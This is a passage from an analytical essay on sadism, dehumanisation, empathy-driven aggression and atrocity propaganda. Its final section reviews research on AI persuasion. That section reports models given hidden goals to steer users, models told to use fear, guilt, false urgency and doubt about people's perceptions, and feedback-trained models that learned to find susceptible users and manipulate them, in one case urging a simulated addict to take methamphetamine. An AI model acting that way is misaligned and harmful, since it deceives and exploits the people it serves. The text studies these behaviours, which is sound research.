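In *Increased Frontotemporal Activation During Pain Observation in Sexual Sadism* (2012), Harenski and colleagues scanned the brains of fifteen violent sexual offenders, eight of them sadists, while they looked at pictures, some of which showed someone in pain. The sadists rated the pain as more severe than the other offenders did, and their amygdalas responded to it more strongly. In the sadists alone, activity in the anterior insula, a region active both when people feel pain and when they see it in others,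 rose with the severity they reported. These men do not appear insensitive to suffering, contrary to what Hobbes's definition would suggest.

In *Atypical Empathic Responses in Adolescents with Aggressive Conduct Disorder* (Decety, Michalska and colleagues, 2009), eight teenagers with a record of serious aggression and eight others watched animated scenes in which people got hurt. Both groups showed activity in brain regions involved in feeling pain, but the aggressive teenagers showed more activity than the others in the amygdala and in the striatum, a region involved in reward. One interpretation is that they found the scenes exciting or enjoyable.

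Each group in these comparisons had seven or eight people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the differences. The amygdala and striatum also respond to many things besides pleasure, so neither study shows that participants enjoyed what they saw. *Association of Callous Traits with Reduced Neural Response to Others' Pain in Children with Conduct Problems* (Lockwood et al., 2013) reports weaker responses to other people's pain, including in the anterior insula, in a larger group of children with conduct problems. The studies may not conflict, because most aggressive children are not sadists and only some of them may find pain exciting. But they don't show whether sadists share their victims' pain, and even the strongest responses could come from close attention to something a person likes to look at.

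In *Constructing the Cyber-troll*, Sest and March (2017) surveyed Australian adults and found that internet trolls, people who deliberately upset others online, tended to score higher on psychopathy and sadism and lower on affective empathy. Among people high in psychopathy, those who reported more cognitive empathy trolled more. Sest and March conclude that such trolls predict and recognise their victims' distress without feeling it. We would expect this if sadism needs a sense of the victim's suffering, but the survey measured empathy by self-report, so the answers may reflect the trolls' confidence in their insight rather than its accuracy.

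### Sadists report little empathy

In surveys, people with higher sadism scores usually report less affective and less cognitive empathy. The lower cognitive empathy seems to conflict with the view that sadists must understand their victims.

The result for affective empathy is easier to explain. A sadist who enjoys seeing someone cry will truthfully say that it doesn't upset him, and Vachon and Lynam criticized most empathy scales for not distinguishing enjoyment of suffering from indifference to it.

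The questionnaires probably also explain part of the negative link with cognitive empathy, because they reveal little about skill. A man who tries to understand only the people he torments may well rate himself low on it, since he ignores everyone else.

The argument also doesn't require sadists to read others better than most people do. Everyone who writes poison-pen letters must be able to write, but nobody would expect them to write better than their neighbours. Suppose 95 per cent of people can read others well enough to be effective sadists, and that 6 per cent of them are sadists, while none of the other 5 per cent are. Sadism then requires the ability, yet the correlation between the two is only about 0.06. A slight tendency for callous people to take less interest in others would be enough to make the correlation negative. Averages may also hide a few perceptive sadists, like the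 small group of dark cognitive empaths that Galán and colleagues found.

The remaining possibility is that many sadists read people badly. They may prefer crude methods because they miss signs of suffering subtler than screams and tears. This would be consistent with the first two premises and a weak version of the third, since it takes little insight to cause physical pain. It would count against the popular idea that sadists are especially perceptive about other people's minds, which the surveys don't support. A test that paid people for reading others correctly would show whether sadists lack the skill or seldom bother to use it.

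### Whether the cruel see their victims as human

If a sadist needs a sense of his victim's suffering, he can't regard the victim as a mere thing. This is at odds with a familiar explanation of atrocities, that the perpetrators stop seeing their victims as human. Nussbaum argues that Nazi propaganda, which portrayed Jews as vermin and disease, made killing easier by blocking the empathy that Germans would otherwise have felt. According to Philosophy Talk, Bloom accepts that dehumanisation causes some violence, but holds that prototypical cruelty, which involves degradation, humiliation and torture, requires the perpetrator to recognise the victim's humanity.

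The philosopher Kate Manne similarly argues in *Down Girl* (2018), a book about misogyny, that seeing people as human does not guarantee kindness to them, because only a human being can be a rival, a traitor or an insolent subordinate. A man who punishes his wife for leaving him thinks she owes him loyalty and is angry because she has a will of her own, so he doesn't see her as an object. This fits Hume's theory of malice. Hume thought people compare themselves with those who resemble them, so a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general. If malice also depends on comparison, it should be strongest towards people the malicious person regards as more or less his own kind.

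Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested a version of the claim in *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence*. In surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more willing to accept harm that served a practical purpose, such as sweatshop labour or drone strikes that kill civilians, but not harm they considered deserved, such as capital punishment. In experiments with imaginary scenarios, dehumanising descriptions of strangers made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not more willing to harm them for behaving immorally. Rai and colleagues explain that people who want to punish someone want a victim who can deserve blame, feel pain and understand its meaning.

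This is good evidence that dehumanisation doesn't contribute to every kind of violence. It bears on sadism only indirectly, because wanting a murderer to suffer for his crime is different from enjoying an innocent person's suffering. Hume makes the same distinction in *Of compassion*, where he calls ill will towards someone who has injured us "revenge" and ill will without such a cause "malice". The participants were also giving opinions and imagining what they would do, which is very different from hurting anyone.

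Defenders of the idea of dehumanisation have replied that their opponents define it too strictly. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, argue that it comes in degrees, so people can see a group as less human than their own without denying that its members are human. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks that dehumanisers see their victims as both human and subhuman. In his view, this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous to them, which would explain why they humiliate people they call vermin.

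Smith's answer is hard to test, because a contradictory state of mind is compatible with almost any behaviour. The reply about degrees is more useful, especially if we ask which human qualities the perpetrator denies. Nick Haslam, one of its three proponents, had earlier distinguished between likening people to animals, which denies them refinement and self-control, and likening them to machines, which denies them feeling. A sadist who sees his victim as an animal can still enjoy hurting him, as people who torture cats show, but one who sees his victim as a machine cannot. To enjoy humiliating a victim, the sadist must also believe that the victim cares about his own dignity, because otherwise it could not be injured.

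A sadist can understand a victim's suffering without thinking that the victim's pain or dignity matters morally. Statman argues that people can be cruel without properly understanding their victims' moral standing, and *Empathy Group Identity and the Mechanisms of Exclusion* describes how people may refuse to recognise others whom they have shut out of their community of mutual obligations. A guard can deny that prisoners have any claim on him and still know exactly what would shame them. Dehumanisation is compatible with sadism, and probably makes it easier, if it means denying victims' moral standing, but it rules sadism out if it means failing to notice that they have minds.

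Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, describes both kinds of reaction in *The Drowned and the Saved*. Jewish prisoners on a transport had no toilets, so when the train stopped at a station they had to squat on the platform and between the tracks. The SS escort watched with open amusement. The German passengers were disgusted, and took this as proof that the prisoners were animals who deserved their fate. The passengers' reaction fits the theory of dehumanisation, but the guards' amusement makes more sense if they knew that the prisoners were ashamed.

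## How empathy for one person leads to cruelty towards another

Some people are cruel because they care about someone else. Unlike sadists, they may take no pleasure in their victims' suffering.

Suppose the company is going to keep either Nora or Tom. Ruth, who is fond of Nora, knows that Tom once padded an expenses claim. If she reports him, Nora's job is safe. Ruth hates informing on people, so reporting him costs her 1 point, while Nora gains 5 and Tom loses 8. If she gives Nora's welfare a weight of n and Tom's a weight of t, reporting him scores

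−1 + 5n − 8t

and she will do it if the score is above zero.

| Ruth's attitude | n | t | Score for reporting Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to both | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cares equally about both | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Cares much more about Nora | 1 | 0.2 | **2.4** |
| Cares about Nora and is angry with Tom | 1 | −0.3 | **6.4** |

Ruth harms Tom only because she cares about Nora. If t is 0.2, she feels sorry for him and would gladly save Nora's job in some other way. If she is angry with him, she looks more like a sadist, because she counts his loss as a gain. But unlike a sadist's cruelty, her anger depends on what she thinks he has done, and would probably fade if she found out that he was innocent.

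### Taking sides and getting angry

Adam Smith noticed that when we see one man injure another, our sympathy with the sufferer leads us to share his resentment of the offender. Nora's tears can make Ruth angry in this way, and Ruth then looks for somebody to blame. She would be ashamed to report a colleague for her own benefit, but doing it for Nora feels like loyalty.

In *The Dark Sides of Empathy* (2019), Breithaupt argues that people who watch a quarrel often pick a side quickly and then empathize with it, imagining the quarrel from its point of view. This makes their own side seem more clearly right and the other side worse, so they empathize even more selectively. If he is right, empathy mainly strengthens a choice that people make for other reasons, perhaps because they heard one side's story first.

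In *When empathy leads to aggression*, Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025) showed 110 people, mostly students, short animated scenes in which one person hurt another deliberately or by accident. Participants rated how sorry they felt for the victim, how mean the perpetrator was, and how harshly they would punish him. Those who felt sorrier for the victim wanted harsher punishment, even for accidents. How mean they thought the perpetrator was accounted for about three quarters of this link in the accident scenes and a little under half in the deliberate ones. The results for accidents were much the same in a second study with 310 people.

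The accidents are the most interesting cases, because an accident is no reason to think anyone mean. But participants in the second study recognised accidents as unintentional only 55.5 per cent of the time. Anyone who mistook an accident for an attack had good reason to pity the victim and blame the perpetrator, so misread pictures may explain part of the link between the two responses. People with more callous traits also tended to favour harsher punishment, so sympathy is not the only source of harshness.

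Other results are mixed. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports four studies in which people who scored higher on empathy condemned accidental harm more strongly. In *When the killing has been done*, participants judged killings in moral dilemmas, and the more empathic ones felt more negative towards the killers but did not want to punish them more severely. In a poster abstract published by the Association for Psychological Science, Lasko and Chester found that people did not take revenge on behalf of a victim they didn't know, so people probably get angry on a stranger's behalf more often than they act on it.

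### Atrocity propaganda

Paul could exploit Ruth's loyalty to Nora. Suppose he and Tom share an overtime budget, and Paul wants all of it. He falsely tells Ruth that Tom has been mocking Nora for crying. Ruth reports Tom's expenses, and Paul gets the overtime. Ruth believes she acted for Nora, and Paul did not need to appeal to her self-interest.

Governments have done this on a much larger scale. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti girl introduced only as Nayirah tearfully told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on a hospital floor. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International reported more than 300 such deaths. Several senators mentioned the incubators before the Senate voted for war by 52 to 47 in January 1991.

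A year later John MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*, revealed in the *New York Times* that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped prepare her testimony, on behalf of a group that the Kuwaiti government funded almost entirely. By then Amnesty had withdrawn its claim, and investigators who went to Kuwait after the war had found no reliable evidence that soldiers had killed babies in this way.

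Nobody knows whether the story caused the war. Three senators could have reversed the result by changing their votes, but they also had to consider the invasion itself and the security of the region's oil. Iraqi troops really had tortured and killed Kuwaitis, which made the story easier to believe.

The campaigners needed people who would be horrified by the death of a baby, as nearly everyone would be, and these people did not have to hate Iraqis. The listeners saw a crying girl and felt for the babies she described. They had no way of checking her account, and it must have seemed indecent to ask a weeping child for proof. They heard nothing about the Iraqi conscripts who would die in the war, most of whom had never been near a Kuwaiti hospital.

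In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that shows one victim vividly and leaves the people who will suffer from the response in the dark. He also describes research with Nick Stagnaro in which Americans read about atrocities, such as the kidnapping of journalists in the Middle East, and chose among responses that ranged from doing nothing to a ground invasion. People who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire favoured harsher responses. This fits the idea that empathy makes people easier to recruit for a war, but the participants risked nothing by giving an opinion, and more empathic people may also differ from others in ways unrelated to empathy.

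### Hurting a blameless competitor

People may harm one person for the sake of another even when nobody is to blame. Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin investigated this in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014). In the first of two studies, 69 people recalled a conflict between somebody they cared about and a third person, and reported how they had felt and whether they had confronted the third person.

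In the second study, 162 participants read a letter from a stranger who was short of money after buying a car. The stranger was frightened about this in one version of the letter and not bothered in the other. Buffone and Poulin told half of the participants to imagine how the stranger felt and the rest to read objectively. They then told the participants that the stranger would compete against another student in a maths test for $20, and that the study was about how pain affects performance. Participants decided how much hot sauce the other student would have to eat.

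According to the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), Poulin compares the result to parents who might do something destructive to their child's rival. The psychologist Tom Farsides is much less impressed. Farsides (2015), in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?*, gives the average amounts on a scale that he thinks ran from 1 for no sauce to 7 for three teaspoons. If so, they come to:

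| | Read objectively | Imagined the stranger's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger not bothered | 1.82 teaspoons | 1.46 teaspoons |
| Stranger frightened | 1.29 teaspoons | 1.85 teaspoons |

When the stranger was frightened, people who imagined her feelings gave the competitor about half a teaspoon more than people who read her letter objectively. But they gave almost exactly as much as objective readers did when the stranger wasn't worried. As Farsides points out, the pattern is due at least as much to how little the objective readers gave when the stranger was frightened, and it is hard to see why reading a sad letter objectively should make anyone kinder to a third party. Buffone and Poulin also did not report checking whether the instructions increased empathy.

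Farsides adds that participants may have been trying to help the stranger win, which he would not call aggression. This objection is weaker, at least as far as Ruth is concerned. If people gave a blameless student extra hot sauce to help someone they felt sorry for, they harmed one person out of concern for another, whether or not that counts as aggression.

The first study supports the claim even less. Farsides notes that when the conflict had been emotionally harmful to the person they cared about, participants' empathy did not significantly predict confrontation (p = 0.09). When it had been fairly harmless, more empathic people confronted the other person in fewer ways. The measure was also crude, because it counted calling the police as aggression, and 43 of the 69 participants reported no confrontation. Buffone and Poulin also claim that the effects depend on genes for the oxytocin and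 vasopressin receptors, but this claim rests partly on groups of about four people. The two studies don't settle whether empathy makes people hurt blameless rivals.

### Concern and political hostility

Elections also force people to choose between competitors, but voters usually blame the other side for something. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2016, measuring empathic concern with Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index. The probability of giving the opposing party the worst rating was 27 percentage points higher at the highest possible level of concern than at the lowest. That range spans more than five standard deviations, so it exaggerates the difference between real people. One standard deviation corresponds to roughly 5 points.

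The same people were friendlier towards individual opponents. The most concerned were 32 percentage points more likely than the least concerned to not mind at all if a relative married a supporter of the other party or a neighbour put up its campaign sign. Concerned people may therefore dislike a party for the harm they think it does without disliking its voters.

Simas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,232 students at the University of Houston. The students read about a campus protest that stopped a speech by someone known for insulting either Democrats or Republicans. During the protest, a protester struck a bystander who had come to listen. Students with little empathic concern were equally willing to silence either speaker. Those one standard deviation above average in concern scored 3.77 out of 7 on willingness to silence a speaker who insulted their own party, against 3.22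 for one who insulted the other. They were also more likely to find the bystander's injury at least slightly amusing if he had come to hear a speaker who insulted their own party (68 per cent against 54 per cent).

This finding comes closest to making kind people look like sadists, but more concerned students also felt more sympathy for the bystander, whichever speaker he had come to hear. Someone can be glad that the other side lost and still be sorry that a person got hurt.

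*Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization* (Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher, 2024) repeated both parts in the Netherlands. Among 1,258 voters, those with more concern again liked their favourite party more and their least favourite party less. The effect was small, about 0.12 points of extra dislike on an eleven-point scale for each standard deviation of concern, although most people already rated their least favourite party near zero. In an experiment with 438 students, people were keener to silence speakers from the other side than those from their own, but greater concern did not widen the gap. The sample was too small to test the result about amusement.

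The gap did shrink among students who said they often took other people's perspectives, and it vanished among those who scored highest. But perspective-taking made no such difference in the American experiment, and in the negotiation research it sometimes made competitors greedier, so it is probably not a reliable cure. It may still help people find out whether their anger is justified. Levine argues in *empathy boosts polarization* that blame is appropriate if an opponent is at fault, and that judging this requires engaging with his reasons. Ruth, for example, could have asked Tom whether he had ever mocked Nora.

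### Whether the fault lies in partiality

Defenders of empathy can reply that Ruth is right to care about Nora and only cares too little about Tom. The formula partly supports this. If n is 1, Ruth leaves Tom alone once t exceeds 0.5, so she can care almost twice as much about Nora as about Tom without harming him. Cikara (2014) calls the tendency to feel less empathy for outsiders the intergroup empathy bias, but notes that "bias" here means a tendency, not an error. Few people would want a mother to care as much about strangers as about her own children, but she does have to care enough about strangers not to hurt them for her children's sake.

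Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, proposed that the gap between empathy for one's own group and for another group would predict hostility better than empathy in general. They surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. In all three surveys, people with more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm. The reverse was true of people with more empathy for their own group. The surveys cannot show whether the lack of empathy or the hostility came first, since people who already dislike a group may stop empathizing with it.

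Bloom recommends replacing shared feeling with a calmer compassion, in which we want people to do well without feeling their pain. This may not be enough unless the compassion is also impartial. Simas and colleagues, Gillissen and colleagues, and Camara and colleagues all measured concern or sympathy, which is much closer to Bloom's compassion than to shared feeling. If Ruth calmly wants the best for Nora and gives no thought to Tom, she will still report him.

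Experiments suggest that people can become less partial, at least briefly. *Minding the Gap* reports three experiments in which short descriptions of people, or shifting attention from their group to their minds, narrowed the gap in empathy between groups. The descriptions made participants less partial without making them more empathic overall. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, participants received an unfair share of some money and judged how a third person punished whoever had treated them unfairly. Those who had learned that this person was in need considered full punishment less appropriate, and partial or no punishment more appropriate.

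Concern for one person does not always turn people against another. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* cites a study in which feeling compassion for a stranger made people punish someone else's bad behavior less severely. The result may differ from Ruth's case because helping the stranger did not require hurting the offender.

*Failing Motivated Empathy Interventions* reports four preregistered studies with 3,782 participants, in which several brief attempts to increase empathy for outsiders and donations to them generally failed. Persuading people that empathy is a limited resource, however, reduced their empathy. If it is easier to make people withhold empathy than extend it, a propagandist who wants to narrow their concern has an advantage over anyone trying to make them fairer.

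## Whether AI systems gain influence by reading the person

Many people now tell chatbots what frightens them, much as they would tell a friend over coffee, and a company that wanted to exploit them would not have to win each person's trust separately. A common fear is that AI systems will work out what moves each user and use it to steer them. This would require that the systems read people well and that reading them well makes the systems more persuasive. There is much less evidence for the second condition than for the first.

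### What AI systems can infer about people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models got 81 per cent right on average, against 56 per cent for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. In tests of this kind, the test-taker usually reads a description of a situation and says what somebody in it feels or what would help. Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about grief, envy and embarrassment, so it is not very surprising that they can answer questions about how such feelings usually go. The published questions may also have been in their training data, although ChatGPT-4 could write new versions of all five tests, which it could hardly have done from remembered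 answers alone. The scores show good general knowledge of emotions, but not that a model could tell whether a particular person's silence means fear or suspicion.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty participants texted a chatbot for a month, with about 159 messages each. An AI system then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values such as tradition and self-direction. The predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, though the system tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Thirteen of the twenty left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect people. The participants' confidence may be more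 worrying than the system's accuracy, since a person who feels understood may lower their guard even if the system has understood them only moderately well.

A manipulator would also benefit from knowing whether someone is about to give in. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then used each conversation and the first rating to predict the second. The predicted changes in belief correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46.

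The models' errors were still large. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so always predicting no change would produce an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by an average of 14.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 were wrong by 15.9 and 16.6, slightly worse than predicting no change. When Shen and colleagues added each person's age, income, personality scores and moral values, only one of the four models improved noticeably. All four are older than the best systems of 2026, which may do better.

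### Personal data in a debate

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did more than any other experiment to raise alarm about personalisation. In it, 900 participants held short online debates against either a human or GPT-4. The experiment also varied whether the opponent received basic social and demographic facts about the participant, and whether the topic was one on which people hold weak, moderate or strong opinions, giving twelve conditions.

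When GPT-4 with the personal data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The same result often appears as an 81 per cent increase in the odds, which sounds more dramatic but is equivalent, since 64.4 / 35.6 = 1.81. The confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26 to 161 per cent, so GPT-4's true share of wins could be anywhere from about 56 to 72 per cent.

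This figure compares GPT-4, when it had the data, with human opponents, so it combines any gain from the data with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. The experiment also tested GPT-4 without the data, and comparing the two versions would separate these effects. But 900 people in twelve conditions is only about 75 in each, too few to detect a modest difference between the versions. Shen and colleagues fairly cite the experiment for the finding that a model with a little demographic data is markedly more persuasive than a human, but this leaves open whether the data made the difference.

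### Facts against profiles

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personal data directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

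Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model the person's initial rating and the reasons they had written down for it. A second method trained the model on successful conversations together with the participants' attitudes and nine facts about each of them, such as age, ideology and party. The third used a reward model, a second AI system that scores several possible replies and picks the one it expects to change the person's mind most, and gave it all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points of persuasion, and none of the methods ever added more than one point. Other changes usually did more:

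| Change to the AI system | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 |
| A reward model without personal data, on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated) | 1.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model without personal data, on open models | 2.3 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

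The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these gains to the quantity of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. It didn't matter much whether the claims were true. When the team told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, it became more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

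Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, one of which, deep canvassing, comes close to persuasion by empathy. In this door-to-door campaigning technique, the campaigner asks open questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Models instructed to use it were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. This is a weak test of the technique, because a model may do it badly and a nine-minute text chat is a poor setting for it.

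A small effect of personalisation makes sense if facts move most people to a similar extent. As the calculation with Paul's four appeals showed, reading someone is worthwhile only if the right appeal works much better on them than the others. Many people have thought only briefly about questions of public policy, so a stream of new facts may work on almost everybody. Advertisements may be different. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier experiment by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages AI wrote to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ partly because researchers mean different things by personalisation.

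The comparison is also flawed because the model without personal data could still see everything the person typed. If someone wrote that she opposed a new housing scheme because her street floods, the model could talk about drainage without any profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that may already contain most of the useful information.

Other results from the same experiments hint that reading the conversation matters more. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. This may be because the models answered each person's objections, but a conversation also contains more text and holds people's attention for longer.

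The second hint comes from the reward model, which scored each possible reply based on the conversation so far and so could have learned to fit replies to the person. In open models it added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of those points. This estimate is rough, because each extra claim may add more persuasion in models that make few claims, but most of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps a better fit with the person or just better wording.

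### Why AI out-persuades experts

If AI systems persuade better than humans because they understand people, their advantage should shrink against humans who also understand people well. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 members of the public who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The four best in each group won prizes of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, these persuaders and several AI models tried to persuade British participants on ten policy questions, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a human.

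Conversations with AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, the tournament winners by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. After eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place, the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

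The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested AI models that had to write messages as short and as slow as the debaters'. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from delivering large quantities of information quickly.

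This is good evidence that the advantage depends on speed and length, since the experiment varied both deliberately. The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is weaker, and the debaters' results are hard to reconcile with it. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The unconstrained AI made eight times as many and was 4.1 points more persuasive, so each doubling of the claims added about 1.4 points. The constrained AI made 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters and should have beaten them by nearly 2 points if only the number of claims mattered, but they tied. The debaters must have made up for their fewer claims in some other way, perhaps with a better sense of which claim would move the person they were talking to. If so, reading people may matter, and humans may still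 be better at it.

The human persuaders' conversations offer little support for this. In 71 per cent of them, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI was 6 points more persuasive than the people who held them. But the persuaders reported their own strategies, and one who intended to listen may not have understood the partner.

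In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years talked to participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they rated it higher on all fourteen items about persuasive techniques too, which suggests that people who had just given money thought well of their conversation partner in every respect.

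### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

In all of these studies, the AI argued openly for a position. Under the definition used earlier, presenting evidence is not manipulation, although overwhelming someone with claims they have no time to check may come close. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

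Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read a set of cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards an option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. In the other, they told it only to pursue the goal and not to deceive.

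In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies, against 8.8 per cent for the other version. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective. Both usually outperformed the cards on investments, but less consistently on policy. The manipulative version was clearly more effective than the other on only two measures. It more often strengthened the views of people who already leaned towards its position on investments, and more often reversed people's preferences about supplements.

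Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while replies that disparaged other people or made participants distrust their surroundings were associated with more. This doesn't show that fear and guilt fail, because a model may use them when the person is already resisting, just as doctors prescribe stronger drugs to sicker patients. Akbulut and colleagues don't single out one cause of the model's influence. They conclude that it varies with the subject and the country, and that the number of manipulative tactics predicts it poorly.

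Shen and colleagues' conversations also involved hidden goals, some harmful and some meant to benefit the user. For instance, a participant might ask whether to start investing and talk to an assistant with the hidden goal of getting people to put more money into risky investments. Hidden harmful goals roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief. Automated detectors of manipulative language were almost useless for predicting how far beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which a model with only a hidden objective was nearly as effective as one that used explicit psychological strategies. Deliberate emotional pressure thus seems to add little to the influence of an assistant that has a hidden goal and that people already trust for advice.

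Shen and colleagues gave half of the assistants with hidden goals information about the user's personality, moral values and life goals, along with instructions to exploit it. This design could have shown what personalisation adds, but they do not report whether these assistants changed beliefs more than the others. The experiment would have detected an effect of five points, but it would probably have missed a small one. The changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 points would require roughly 43,000 people in each group.

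### Learning whom to manipulate

AI systems might also learn to read people without anyone telling them to. Many developers train their models on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models to earn approval from simulated users, played by other language models, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One encouraged a simulated user, a recovering drug addict, to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work.

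Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Training would favour this if, to use invented figures, an honest reply earned approval from half of all users, and a manipulative reply earned it from 90 per cent of susceptible users but only 10 per cent of the others.

| What the model does | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
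|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 90% | 50% | 50.8% |

A model that manipulates every user loses a lot of approval, but one that can recognise susceptible users and manipulate only them gains 0.8 points. Training rewards even small gains, and this one is so small that a developer who looked only at overall approval would not notice anything wrong. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour with additional safety training and an AI judge that filtered out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

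The study shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but the simulated users made it easier. Their vulnerability was scripted, and a model can probably spot a weakness more easily when another model is acting it out than when a real person is hiding it. The 2025 political experiments partly test this with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict whose opinions would shift and which reply would shift them, and giving it personal data added less than one point. But they trained it to change opinions rather than win approval, and they did not design it to look for a vulnerable minority.

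The averages from that research could also hide such a group. Personalisation would produce an average gain of 0.43 points if it made every conversation slightly more persuasive, but also if it moved one person in fifty by an extra 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else. The second possibility is much more alarming, and we can't tell from the published average whether it is true.

### The limits of paid conversations

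Experiments so far show that AI systems change political opinions slightly more when they have facts about the person. They have not shown that reading the person's feelings during a conversation adds anything, because none removed that ability while leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. An experiment could do this by giving some participants replies that the model wrote for someone else with the same opinion, and comparing their change in opinion with that of participants who had an ordinary conversation. The replies would have to be general enough not to sound absurd, but the difference would measure how much responding to the particular person adds to the model's influence.

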